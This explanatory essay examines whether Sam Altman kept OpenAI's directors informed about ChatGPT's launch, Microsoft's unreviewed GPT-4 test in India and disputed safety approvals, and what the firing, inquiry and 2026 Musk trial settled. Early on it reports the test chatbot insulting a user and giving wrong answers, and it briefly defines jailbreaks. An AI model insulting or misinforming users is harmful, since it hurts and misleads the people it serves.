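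The known harm was small. Gupta got a string of insults, and another user got a wrong answer about Twitter. The missing approval was still more than a formality, because nobody could know the result of a review that had not happened, even if it might have approved the test. David Schizer, the nonprofit expert hired by Musk's lawyers, testified at the trial about another release that had allegedly skipped its review. Piedmont Exedra reported his opinion that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. The same reasoning applies to the test in India, because without a review OpenAI and Microsoft would have been relying on luck.

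### How OpenAI's directors heard

When the Times article says that "the board learned of the tests" and did nothing, it is referring to the Deployment Safety Board, which readers could mistake for OpenAI's board of directors. The article does not quote Kokotajlo on when the directors heard about the tests.

Hagey's report is the main source. According to Windows Central's summary, an independent director learned of the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it. The summary does not name the director or the employee. Toner's deposition shows that at least one outside director eventually knew of a Microsoft release that lacked the panel's approval, but not that she was the director in Hagey's story.

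The summary also gives no date for the meeting. If it took place before Microsoft announced the new Bing, the director still had time to raise the matter with Altman and ask that the panel review GPT-4 before many more people used it. If it was after February 2023, GPT-4 was already released, and the director could only ask why nobody had said anything.

It is also unclear whether Altman knew about the test at the time of that meeting. Windows Central writes that he "still didn't share the information", which implies that he had it. That is plausible, because an OpenAI employee knew about the test and a chief executive usually hears about trouble with his main partner. But if Microsoft had gone ahead without telling OpenAI, the news may have reached junior staff first. The published account does not include Altman's explanation, so he may have withheld the news or not known about it.

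If he did know, his silence is harder to defend than his silence about ChatGPT. Developers had been using the model behind ChatGPT for months, while GPT-4 was new and OpenAI had not yet released it to anyone. Even a board with no interest in product launches would also want to know, given its duty to the mission, that OpenAI's largest investor had not followed the safety procedure the two companies shared.

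The evidence that an outside director learned of the test from an employee is fairly good, because the story is specific and comes from an established newspaper. The evidence that Altman knowingly kept the test from the board is weaker.

### Who controls a partner's release?

OpenAI's own employees put ChatGPT online, so a director could have found out the launch date by asking the right person there. Bing, however, belonged to Microsoft. Once OpenAI had shared the model, Microsoft's engineers could apparently decide who would use it and when, and OpenAI's staff had no launch of their own to prepare.

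Suppose that Larkfield, the invented company with the app for tenants, lets a property website use its model, and the website tests a chat service on tenants in one city. At the next board meeting, a careful director asks whether Larkfield is launching anything that month, and the chief executive honestly answers no. But tenants are getting legal advice from Larkfield's model, and the director can't know this unless the website has told Larkfield and someone at Larkfield has told the board.

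In OpenAI's case, Microsoft's teams were responsible for bringing a GPT-4 test to the panel. Microsoft did not answer to OpenAI's directors, so they depended on Altman or his colleagues to tell them about it. If the allegations are true, Microsoft failed to get the review and OpenAI's leadership failed to tell the board afterwards. Altman could not have given advance notice of a test he hadn't heard of, but he could have told the directors as soon as he found out.

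News of the Indian test also did not spread well inside Microsoft. The representative on the support forum did not recognise the chatbot, and Parakhin believed there had been no complaints of this kind. Semafor's reporter thought executives could be forgiven for missing a few forum posts but should have known that chatbots tend to misbehave when users provoke them. Windows Central concluded in 2023 that Microsoft had been either ignorant of its chatbot's behaviour or negligent in releasing it.

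Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that conversations like his would be "impossible to discover in the lab". If so, a limited trial with real users is a sensible way to find problems before a worldwide launch. But somebody has to read what the users report, and in India it seems that nobody with authority over the product did. Because Microsoft's own executives had missed the complaints, OpenAI's directors were unlikely to hear about them from Microsoft.

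It is less certain how far OpenAI could have stopped Microsoft. The closest comparison is the launch of Bing Chat. In June 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of building a chatbot on the unreleased GPT-4. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*, OpenAI warned of "inaccurate or bizarre" replies. Microsoft released Bing Chat anyway. Either OpenAI had no right to prevent the release, or it chose not to use that right. OpenAI got much of its money and computing power from Microsoft, so it would have found a veto hard to use.

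OpenAI had the most control before it handed over the model. It could have made written consent a condition of any test with the public, or insisted on seeing the panel's approval first. Afterwards it could have asked Microsoft to suspend the Indian test, told its own members of the panel to oppose a wider release, or held back later models. The panel was a weak safeguard once Microsoft had gone ahead, because it was a joint body and some members would have had to act against their own company's product. OpenAI's directors could not give orders to Microsoft, but they could have told Altman to take any of these steps.

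The directors could also set terms directly when they voted on Microsoft's investment contract in 2023. Directors who knew that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on the public without the joint review could have asked for a clause about such tests before they agreed. Whether any outside directors knew in time depends on the date of the meeting in Hagey's story.

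## Were directors and executives told the truth about safety approvals?

Sam Altman probably gave OpenAI's directors wrong information about safety approvals at least once, but nobody has shown that he knew it was wrong. While the complaints about ChatGPT and the Indian test concern things he did not say, others concern statements he made. In late 2022 he reportedly told the board that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. Later, probably in 2023, he allegedly told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the panel's review. The directors heard about that remark only when Murati passed it on.

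### Three changes to GPT-4

Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal reported both the story of the three changes and how the directors heard about India. According to her account, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in "winter 2022" that the joint panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. *OpenAI #12*, Mowshowitz's commentary on Hagey's article, adds that Altman made the claim explicitly. Mowshowitz is not a neutral reader, since he thinks the board was right to dismiss Altman, but the two summaries agree on the facts.

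"Winter 2022" almost certainly means the end of 2022, because OpenAI had not finished training GPT-4 at the start of that year. The conversation therefore took place within weeks of the ChatGPT launch and probably before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Directors who knew that two approvals were missing could still have asked the panel to finish its work before the release.

Neither summary identifies the enhancements. They could have been new abilities in the model or new ways of offering it to customers, which carry different risks. "Somewhat controversial" suggests that people had already argued about them, which would explain why the board wanted to know what the panel had decided. A missing approval also matters more for a disputed change than for a routine one.

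According to Gizmodo's *Anonymous Sources Detail Sam Altman’s Alleged Untrustworthiness in New Report*, which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker, the error came to light when a director asked for documentation of the approvals and it did not support what Altman had said. The director was presumably Toner. But in Gizmodo's version, Altman said that the panel had approved GPT-4, with no mention of three enhancements. That would be a different claim, and perhaps a true one, since the panel did review GPT-4 at some point. Hagey's version is more specific and harder to explain as loose wording.

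Altman's public answers have been general. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's lawyers used testimony from Toner, Murati and Ilya Sutskever to attack Altman's credibility at the 2026 trial. He disagrees with the witnesses who accused him of misleading them, presumably including on the GPT-4 approvals, but that does not explain why the directors believed that the panel had approved all three changes.

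### What the lawyer said

The jury saw Murati's video deposition on 6 May 2026, the same day as Toner's. Harrison Dupré (2026), relying on The Verge's reporting, writes in *Under Threat of Perjury* that Murati said Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety panel. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no".

A year earlier, Hagey had described what seems to be the same exchange. Al-Sibai writes in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that Altman made the claim on Slack, the messaging service OpenAI used, and that Murati later gave the board a screenshot. The accounts differ on what Altman claimed and how the lawyer answered.

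| Account | Model or product | What Altman allegedly claimed | The lawyer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison Dupré | A new model, not named | The legal team had cleared it to bypass the panel | Not given |
| Mowshowitz | GPT-4 Turbo | The legal department had said it did not have to go through the joint review | He did not say that |
| Al-Sibai | A specific ChatGPT product | A lawyer had said it did not need any safety review | He never made such an assertion |
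| Gizmodo | Not named | The general counsel's view supported a reduced need for safety approvals | He was "confused where sam got that impression" |

The model was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Lawyers who questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025 also connected the claim with GPT-4 Turbo, and they identified Jason Kwon as the lawyer Altman had cited. Al-Sibai's phrase "any safety review" is probably too broad, because the other detailed accounts of the claim mention only the joint panel, and a model that skipped the panel could still have gone through OpenAI's own tests.

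Kwon's answer matters more than the name of the model. "Confused where sam got that impression" is milder than the flat contradiction "He did not say that," because it allows that Altman had the impression and that he and Kwon may have discussed something similar. It deserves more weight than the paraphrases because it is the only direct quotation of Kwon among these accounts.

The four accounts also rely on fewer than four witnesses. Sutskever included the episode in the memo about Altman that he sent to the outside directors, but he testified that the screenshots in that part came from Murati and that he had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the panel. He had once thought he knew whether Altman wanted it to, but later realised that his knowledge was second-hand. The underlying evidence is Altman's message, Kwon's reply and Murati's testimony about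 them.

This evidence is still stronger than the evidence for the three enhancements, because Altman apparently put his claim in writing. Murati now runs a rival AI company and testified that Altman undermined her, so she has some reason to judge him harshly. But Khaleej Times reported that she also said she had wanted him to remain chief executive. She would also have taken a large risk by inventing an exchange that Kwon could deny.

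Mowshowitz considers skipping the panel "not crazy" but misreporting the lawyer's opinion unacceptable. The distinction is sound, because the need for a review was debatable. GPT-4 Turbo was a new version of a model the panel had already reviewed, and the thresholds for a fresh review left room for argument. Altman could have told Murati that he thought the review was unnecessary, and she could have disagreed. An engineer would find it much harder to argue with a legal opinion, so she might have dropped the subject.

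Murati worked with Kwon, so she could ask him. If she had taken Altman's word for it, OpenAI might have released the model without the review, and the directors would have had no reason to suspect that anyone had skipped it.

### Silence, incomplete news and false news

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company with the legal app for tenants, plans to add three features on 1 June. The app will write letters to landlords, advise on evictions and store tenants' documents. Larkfield's lawyers must review each feature, and by 20 May they have approved only the first.

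If the chief executive says nothing, the directors get no notice and find out about the features in June, when tenants start using them. If the chief executive writes that all three features are coming and that the lawyers have approved the letters, the notice is accurate but incomplete, and a careful director will ask about the other two. If the email says that the lawyers have approved all three, the notice is wrong, and the same director has no reason to ask. She may even reassure a colleague who was worried about evictions.

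Part-time directors who aren't told about a public launch will probably find out eventually, because the public can see the product. Toner found out about ChatGPT from Twitter. Nobody could have found out about the GPT-4 approvals that way, because the model would have looked the same to users whether or not the panel had approved every change. A director could learn that the assurance was wrong only from the panel's records or from someone who knew what was in them.

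Asking for those records is also awkward, because it means doubting a plain answer from the chief executive. Most of what management told OpenAI's outside directors was presumably true. A part-time director who checked every statement would have had little time for anything else and would usually have found nothing wrong.

The outside directors were also poorly placed to judge GPT-4 themselves. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Nathan Labenz describes testing GPT-4 before its release and a later encounter with the board. He says the board had not tried the model before its early release and did not know about GPT-4 "jailbreaks", requests worded to get around a model's safety limits. He can only have meant the outside directors. If he is right, they were relying on the panel's approval because they had no knowledge of their own. A false report of that approval would have left them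 worse off than no report, because they would have stopped trying to find out.

Wrong information given to a board is easier to prove than a failure to inform it, because it can be checked against records. People still argue about whether Altman should have told the directors about ChatGPT, which is a matter of judgement. Toner needed a reason to ask for the documents on the approvals, but once she had them, she could check whether the panel had approved three enhancements or one.

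### Could these have been honest mistakes?

Altman may have misunderstood what the panel's approval covered. If the panel had approved GPT-4 in general, or one enhancement that resembled the others, he could have believed the decision applied to all three. Gizmodo's version of the claim fits this explanation fairly well, but Hagey's fits it less well because saying that a panel approved three enhancements is a claim about each of them.

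Altman may instead have claimed approval too early. The panel's members could have agreed to the changes in a meeting but not yet recorded the decision, or he could have expected their approval within days and spoken as if he had it. Toner's remark that the panel's procedures became "less slapdash" gives this some support, because a busy chief executive can easily lose track of decisions that nobody records properly.

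The summaries of Hagey's reporting do not include the panel's later decisions, which would help to test this explanation. If the panel approved the other two enhancements a week later without asking for changes, Altman was careless about timing. If it rejected them or demanded new safeguards, he had assured the directors of a result that the panel was not willing to give. Either way, the directors would have believed that the checking was finished when it was not.

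The claim of legal clearance could have an innocent explanation. Kwon might have said that a modified version of an approved model probably did not need a new review, and Altman might have repeated this to Murati as a firm opinion. Kwon's reported confusion is consistent with that, and Murati's "no" is at least partly consistent with it. Her answer, to a question about whether Altman was telling the truth, shows that she thought the statement was untrue, but not what Altman believed when he wrote it.

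Murati's broader testimony is less favourable to Altman. She said she was concerned that he told one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", and that he was at times deceptive with her. Both disputed statements also made a safety review look more complete, or less necessary, than it was, whereas random mistakes would sometimes err the other way.

But the people who collected these examples were looking for signs of dishonesty. Sutskever testified that the outside directors had asked him to gather supporting screenshots, and he wanted Altman dismissed. A memo written for that purpose would leave out any time Altman was too cautious about an approval, or was right. Two misleading statements would look less like a habit if he had made hundreds of accurate ones over the same period, but nobody has published a count.

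Altman's reaction to the correction would be better evidence of his intentions than the statement itself. After Toner found that two approvals were missing, an honest chief executive would normally write to the whole board, say which changes the panel had not approved and explain the error. The published summaries mention no such message, though a short summary could easily leave one out. The board's emails from the weeks after Toner's request should show whether he sent one.

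## What did the firing, the inquiry and the trial settle?

The firing, the inquiry and the trial did not settle whether Sam Altman should have told OpenAI's directors about the launches, or whether he misled them about safety approvals. The board that dismissed him in November 2023 gave a brief reason and no examples. OpenAI then hired a law firm to examine the dismissal, but published only a short summary of its findings. In 2026 several former directors testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit. The trial produced most of the sworn evidence about the launches, but the jury based its verdict on when Musk had sued.

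### The dismissal and the return

*OpenAI announces leadership transition* (OpenAI, 2023), published on 17 November 2023, said that Altman would leave as chief executive and as a director. The directors had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered their work. Greg Brockman was no longer to chair the board but was to keep his job. This left Ilya Sutskever and the three remaining outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, on the board.

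The directors did not mention ChatGPT, India or safety approvals in the statement, and they apparently told Altman no more in private. Lopatto and Field reported that he testified the directors would say only that he had not been consistently candid, and would not explain why. He warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and they answered that it was too late to stop it.

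People began to leave OpenAI, and on 21 November the company decided to rehire Altman. Toner and McCauley lost their seats, while D'Angelo stayed on the board. Sutskever had changed sides and signed a letter supporting Altman's return. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever said he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. Wanting Altman back for that reason does not mean withdrawing the complaints about him. At the trial Sutskever confirmed that he had written the 2023 memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

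The launches were a small part of the directors' reasons for firing Altman. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and that the process began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns", which Piedmont Exedra lists as resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior leaders had raised. Not telling the board about ChatGPT would count as resistance to oversight, and the disputed approvals would be among the alleged lies. But the board kept Altman in his job for almost a year after ChatGPT came out, so it seems unlikely that the directors would have dismissed him over that launch alone.

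The directors' refusal to give examples made the facts harder to establish later. Toner first publicly described the ChatGPT episode in May 2024, 18 months after the launch. The India story came out that June, and the details of the disputed approvals came out in 2025. If the directors had listed their examples in November 2023, Altman would have had to answer each one while people still remembered the events. According to Robertson and colleagues, Mira Murati, who served briefly as interim chief executive, told the court that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Some testimony blamed bad legal advice for the way the board acted, but experts quoted in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) said poor governance was the more likely cause.

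### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December 2023 a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and OpenAI executives. OpenAI announced the result in March 2024, together with Altman's return to the board.

According to the company's summary, WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had lost trust in him and had acted in a hurry, without conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. WilmerHale nevertheless concluded that the board's statement of 17 November had accurately described its decision and reasons. In that statement, the directors claimed to have followed a "deliberative review process", which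 is hard to reconcile with a decision made without a full inquiry.

Both findings would be correct whether Altman had kept several launches from the directors or none. If the statement gave the board's reasons accurately, then the directors did act because they thought Altman had not been candid, but OpenAI's summary leaves open whether they were right. The finding that his conduct did not mandate removal means only that the board could lawfully have kept him. A board can dismiss a chief executive for conduct much less serious than would require removal.

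WilmerHale also found that the directors had not acted out of concern about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the pace of development, the company's finances, or what it told investors, customers or partners. These findings do not reject the launch complaints, because the list does not include statements to the board, which were what Toner complained about. She did not claim that ChatGPT was dangerous. The disputed approvals are closer to product safety, but there too the complaint was that Altman had given people wrong information about a review. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, told reporters that it was "simply a breakdown in trust" and that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024).

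OpenAI did not release the full report, as O'Brien and Hadero of the Associated Press noted, and the summary does not describe any particular incident. WilmerHale had examined the issues that people had brought to the old board, which presumably included at least some of the launches and approvals. With so many documents, its lawyers could probably find out more easily than anyone outside OpenAI whether a director had received notice of ChatGPT. Companies often have sound reasons to keep such reports private, since the reports contain legal advice and witnesses speak more freely in confidence. But without the full report, nobody outside OpenAI can use the review as evidence about the launches, for or against Altman.

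Shivon Zilis, who had left the board before the dismissal, objected to this at the trial. According to Robertson and colleagues, she was worried "more than anything else" that WilmerHale had not told the public what really happened. Her complaint is reasonable, but WilmerHale was working for OpenAI's committee, so publication was OpenAI's decision. Toner evidently did not regard the summary as definitive either, because she gave her own examples on a podcast less than three months later.

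The new board had an obvious interest in a result that let it keep Altman, because his dismissal had nearly broken up the company. Taylor said the board's members unanimously considered Altman and Brockman the right leaders. D'Angelo's agreement deserves some weight, because he had also been on the board that dismissed Altman and had presumably seen much of what Toner and McCauley had seen. But he was judging who should run OpenAI from then on, and he could have backed Altman while still believing that Altman had failed to keep the directors informed.

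### Why a lawsuit about donations turned to board notice

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, filed the lawsuit in August 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of unjustly enriching themselves and of breach of charitable trust, which means using money given for a charitable purpose for something else. He accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), he wanted up to $150 billion returned to OpenAI's nonprofit and Altman and Brockman removed from their posts.

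None of these claims was about whether directors were told of a launch, but Musk's lawyers used the directors' complaints as supporting evidence. A nonprofit can own a profitable company and still serve its mission if its directors control the company, and they cannot control what they do not know about. The Daily Journal reported that Musk wanted to prove OpenAI had concealed critical decisions from its governing board. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that his lawyers also presented the 2023 firing as evidence that Altman and Brockman were dishonest and no longer serving the charity.

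Even if Musk had fully proved Toner's account of the ChatGPT launch, he would still have had most of his case to prove, because a chief executive might forget to tell the directors about a new product without diverting any of the charity's money.

David Schizer, the nonprofit expert on Musk's side, said it was unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information. But Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, had asked him to assume the facts that Musk's side hoped to prove, including that GPT-4 Turbo had skipped its safety review. His testimony therefore helps in judging how serious the alleged conduct would be, but it is not evidence that the conduct took place. Schizer had never been an expert witness before and estimated his fees so far at between $300,000 and $375,000.

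OpenAI had lined up three professors of its own, Daniel Hemel, Peter Frumkin and John Coates, according to *Musk v. Altman* (2026), a preview of the trial by ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Hemel and Frumkin were to explain how nonprofits work with profit-making companies, and Coates was available to answer Schizer on governance and the structure of deals. Most of these subjects concerned money and ownership. OpenAI could dispute Schizer's view of the Microsoft deals without denying that a board needs reliable information.

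The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, kept AI safety largely out of the trial. "This is not a trial on the safety of AI", she told the lawyers, according to Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman — Day 4*. Law360 reported that she would not let them respond to jurors' questions about the subject. The jury heard an allegation that OpenAI had skipped a safety review, but the trial was poorly suited to establishing what the Deployment Safety Board had examined and when.

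The trial was also a poor place to find out what Altman had told the directors. Molo asked him whether he always told the truth, and Altman replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Molo then listed people who had called Altman a liar, for more than ten minutes by Lopatto and Field's count, until the judge wanted him to move on. Altman responded with a general denial, as people usually do to such questions. A more useful question would have been which outside directors he had spoken to about ChatGPT before 30 November 2022, and what he had said.

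### What the jury decided

The nine jurors began deliberating at 8.30 am on 18 May 2026 and reached a verdict before 10.30. They agreed unanimously that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations, which allows three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim. The jury found that any harm to Musk had come before those dates.

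Every disputed launch came after the dates at issue in the jury's questions about timing. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the known complaints from India began the same month, and the arguments over approvals concern late 2022 and 2023. This let the jurors find for OpenAI without deciding any facts about the launches. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reproduces their verdict form, on which they answered only the questions about timing. Field's *Elon Musk loses his case against Sam Altman* (2026) explains that the claim against Microsoft also failed because it depended on the claim of breach.

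The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers did not have to follow its verdict. She accepted it at once and dismissed the claims, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding. She also promised a short written ruling.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called it "a substantive one", according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Savitt has a point, because the two sides disagreed about when Musk knew enough to sue. Musk said he had known enough only in late 2022, when he heard about Microsoft's $10 billion investment. The judge twice refused to end the case early over this disagreement and left it to the jury, which rejected Musk's version. Savitt also said the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts", but they made no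 finding about whether Altman had misled his directors or about the truth of what Toner, McCauley or Zilis had said.

A verdict on the merits might not have helped much, because the jury would have had to decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. Gonzalez Rogers had called that question "a toss-up" when she refused Musk an injunction earlier in the case, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Jurors who thought there was no trust could have stopped there, again without discussing ChatGPT.

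Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact, according to Fortune (2026). In late July, International Business Times still described the appeal as one he had vowed to file, and it reported no decision. His company xAI did appeal that month, but in a different lawsuit, which accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

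### How far to trust the witnesses

With no finding from the court, the testimony is worth only as much as the people who gave it.

| Witness | Under oath? | First-hand knowledge | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Yes, on video | What she was told as a director | Helped to dismiss Altman and lost her seat |
| Tasha McCauley | Yes, on video | What she was told as a director | Helped to dismiss Altman and lost her seat |
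| Shivon Zilis | Yes, in court | What she was told, and how the board reacted | Has children with Musk and works for one of his companies |
| Mira Murati | Yes, on video | Altman's message about the lawyer, and the lawyer's reply | Runs a rival company, but wanted Altman back in 2023 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Yes | Little about the approvals, which he knew of through Murati | Sought the dismissal, then supported the return |
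| Sam Altman | Yes, in court | What he told the board, and what he knew | His job and reputation |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Not for his account of India | None of the Indian test | Strong fears about AI, though he risked his shares to speak |
| Frank Shaw | No | Unclear, as Microsoft's spokesman | Microsoft's reputation |

Testifying under oath makes lying riskier and lets opposing lawyers test an account against documents. OpenAI's lawyer tested Zilis's account this way after she recalled messages in court that she had not remembered in her deposition, telling her, "Your long-lost memories have since been recovered." But people under oath still forget things. When Zilis was shown evidence of her texts to Musk about a Microsoft deal, she said the exchange was "not in my neurons". McCauley's video testimony is also limited because the jury saw only segments of her deposition, and the public mostly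 knows it from the sentences that reporters wrote down.

Toner, McCauley and Zilis are good witnesses to what each of them was told, weaker witnesses to what Altman told other directors, and weaker still on why he stayed silent. The jury heard them three and a half years after the launch, and they could have forgotten an email by then. But Toner remembers seeing the screenshots on Twitter, and people tend to remember where they were when something surprised them or confirmed a suspicion. The delay has probably affected their memory of dates, such as when the board discussed the launch, more than their memory of not having been told.

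Toner and McCauley have an interest in showing that the dismissal was justified, but as independent directors they held no shares in OpenAI. Toner also said that she was used to the board being poorly informed. A witness who was only trying to look good would have left that out, because Toner, as a director, might have demanded better.

Zilis has the closest tie to a party in the case, and Musk's lawyers represented her. But she sent Altman a kind message after his dismissal, and he told the jury that he had valued her advice. More importantly, the claim that the board had no notice of ChatGPT does not depend on her, because Toner's and McCauley's testimony also supports it. She is the only source for the directors' "extreme concern" and the meeting where they raised it.

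Altman knows better than anyone what he told the board, and he had the most to lose. Musk wanted him removed, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Musk's lawyers said Altman also had stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies such as Helion and Cerebras, which have since signed large deals with OpenAI. None of this makes his answers false, but those reported about the launches are so general that little in them can be tested.

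Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) describes testimony that Musk had a hot temper and lacked the technical competence to oversee AI. His credibility hardly matters here, because he had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and could not have known firsthand what its directors heard in 2022.

The sworn evidence is strongest on ChatGPT, because three directors testified firsthand about what they had not been told. It is fairly strong on the lawyer's supposed clearance, because Murati received Altman's message and checked it. It is weakest on the India test, because the only testimony that may concern it is Toner's unclear remark about a Microsoft release.

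## Why does news of a launch fail to reach directors?

Outside directors can miss news of a launch even when nobody is hiding it. At OpenAI they relied mainly on Sam Altman, who would mention a launch only if he thought it important enough. Other people knew about the releases, but telling the directors was not clearly their job. The silence may also have been deliberate, since economists have argued that a chief executive can gain by telling a watchful board less.

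### The routes to a director

A chief executive usually attends board meetings, shapes the agenda and approves the papers. Someone has to select what directors see, because they work part-time and could not read everything the staff write. The chief executive chooses what to pass on by guessing, before a launch, how much it will matter. This works well enough for launches that everyone expects to be large, but a launch that surprises the whole company will surprise the directors too. This is the most charitable explanation of what happened with ChatGPT, and it fits the employees' modest forecasts.

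Other insiders may stay quiet because each assumes that a colleague has told the board. Suppose the head of engineering at Larkfield, an invented company, assumes the chief executive has emailed the directors about the 1 June launch. The chief executive thinks the lawyers covered it in the papers for the last board meeting, but the lawyers wrote those papers before anyone had set a date. The directors hear nothing, although any of these people would have told them if asked.

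OpenAI was especially prone to this mistake because Greg Brockman worked there full time and also chaired the board. An employee who had told Brockman about a launch, or heard him discuss it, could reasonably have believed that "the board" knew. None of the reported testimony describes such a mix-up, so this is only a guess.

| Who could tell a director | Where the route can fail | What happened at OpenAI |
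|---|---|---|
| The chief executive | He thinks the launch is minor, forgets, or prefers not to mention it | Former directors say they had no notice of ChatGPT |
| Other executives | They report to the chief executive, or assume he has done it | Mira Murati gave the board a screenshot, but about a safety review, not a launch date |
| Safety reviewers | They see only what teams bring them, and may report only to management | Some safety staff did not know that ChatGPT had launched |
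| Other employees | They rarely meet directors or see board papers, so they can't tell what is missing | One employee reportedly told a director about the Indian test |
| Partner companies | They answer to their own directors | No published account has Microsoft telling OpenAI's directors about India |
| The press and the public | They find out once the product is already available | Helen Toner learned of ChatGPT from Twitter |

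If the director who heard about the Indian test had gone straight home after the board meeting, the board might have learned of it much later or never. Twitter was a more reliable source because it did not depend on anyone at OpenAI remembering to inform the directors, but they could learn about ChatGPT there only after the launch.

### Waiting for the next meeting

A chief executive who intends to tell the board about launches may still do so too late if he saves the news for scheduled meetings. Suppose a board meets every 91 days, about four times a year, and the company launches a product 14 days after deciding to. If the decision is equally likely to come on any day, the chance that a meeting falls between the decision and the launch is 14 divided by 91, or about 15 per cent. In the other 85 per cent of cases, the next meeting comes after the launch, by about five and a half weeks on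 average.

The odds are worse for a director who relies on the board papers. If management sends them out a week before the meeting, a decision made in that last week comes too late to include. That leaves only seven days in the 91, or about 8 per cent, when a decision would both make it into the papers and come before a meeting held ahead of the launch. Meeting every 30 days would raise the original 15 per cent to 47 per cent, but the directors would have to meet three times as often. If the launch came 60 days after the decision, a quarterly meeting would be in time in about two cases out of three.

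These figures are only an illustration, since the reported testimony does not include the dates of OpenAI's board meetings in 2022 or the day it decided to launch ChatGPT. Launch dates also aren't random, because a team may hurry to finish a product before a meeting, and a chief executive who wanted to avoid a discussion could launch just after one.

When directors get written notice between meetings, the timing of board meetings matters much less. If Larkfield's chief executive emails every director two days after the decision, the directors have 12 days before the app opens. A director who sets aside time for board work once a week will read the email within seven days and still have at least five days to ask a question or request a special meeting. The head of engineering, copied on the email, no longer has to assume that somebody has told the board. The email is also a record, so a court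 would not have to rely on what people remember three years later.

The email does not help if the directors ignore it or if it is wrong. If the chief executive writes only when he thinks a launch is important, he will also send nothing about launches that nobody expects to matter. Altman would probably not have sent an email about ChatGPT. Notice works better if the company agrees beforehand which launches require it.

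### Does a stricter board hear less?

The explanations so far involve accidents of judgement or timing, but a chief executive might also hold information back on purpose. Adams and Ferreira (2007) explain why in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*. A board both advises the chief executive and monitors him, checking his decisions and sometimes stepping in. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice, but the board also monitors him more closely. He has more to lose by sharing information with an independent board because it is a tougher monitor.

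A simplified version of this argument fits in one line. The chief executive shares information when

a > p × c

where *a* is the value to him of better advice, *p* is the increase in the chance that the board will overrule him once it knows, and *c* is the cost to him of being overruled.

Suppose the directors' advice is worth 10 points to Larkfield's chief executive, and he loses 60 points if they overrule him. With a friendly board, telling the directors raises the chance of being overruled from 5 to 15 per cent. His expected loss is 0.10 × 60, or 6 points, which is less than the advice is worth, so he tells them. With a strict board, the chance would rise from 10 to 40 per cent, an expected loss of 18 points, so he keeps quiet. The uninformed strict board then overrules him 10 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the friendly board. These invented numbers illustrate how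 a board chosen for its toughness could end up with less information and less control. This is why Adams and Ferreira conclude that a board friendly to management can sometimes be the best one.

The argument assumes that the board depends on the chief executive for information it can't get publicly, and that he weighs his desire for the directors' advice against his dislike of their interference. The first assumption fits OpenAI's outside directors fairly well. The second is more doubtful for ChatGPT, because Altman may have seen little use for part-time directors' advice on a free chatbot, and he had little reason to fear their interference with something he thought was minor. If so, forgetfulness explains his failure to tell the board at least as well as strategy does.

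Adams and Ferreira's theory seems better suited to releases that Altman could expect the directors to question, such as the disputed changes to GPT-4. But the complaint about those changes is that he told the board something untrue, whereas the theory is about choosing between revealing information and withholding it.

Adams (2009), in *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles*, tested part of the theory by sending a survey to everyone living in Sweden who was a director or chief executive of a company listed there in 2005. She received replies from 502 directors, about 37 per cent of those she had asked. They scored statements about a recent strategic decision from 1 (strong disagreement) to 6 (strong agreement). Directors who said the chief executive often asked them for advice were more likely to say they had received enough information, even after Adams accounted for the director's age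 and experience, the size of the company and other differences.

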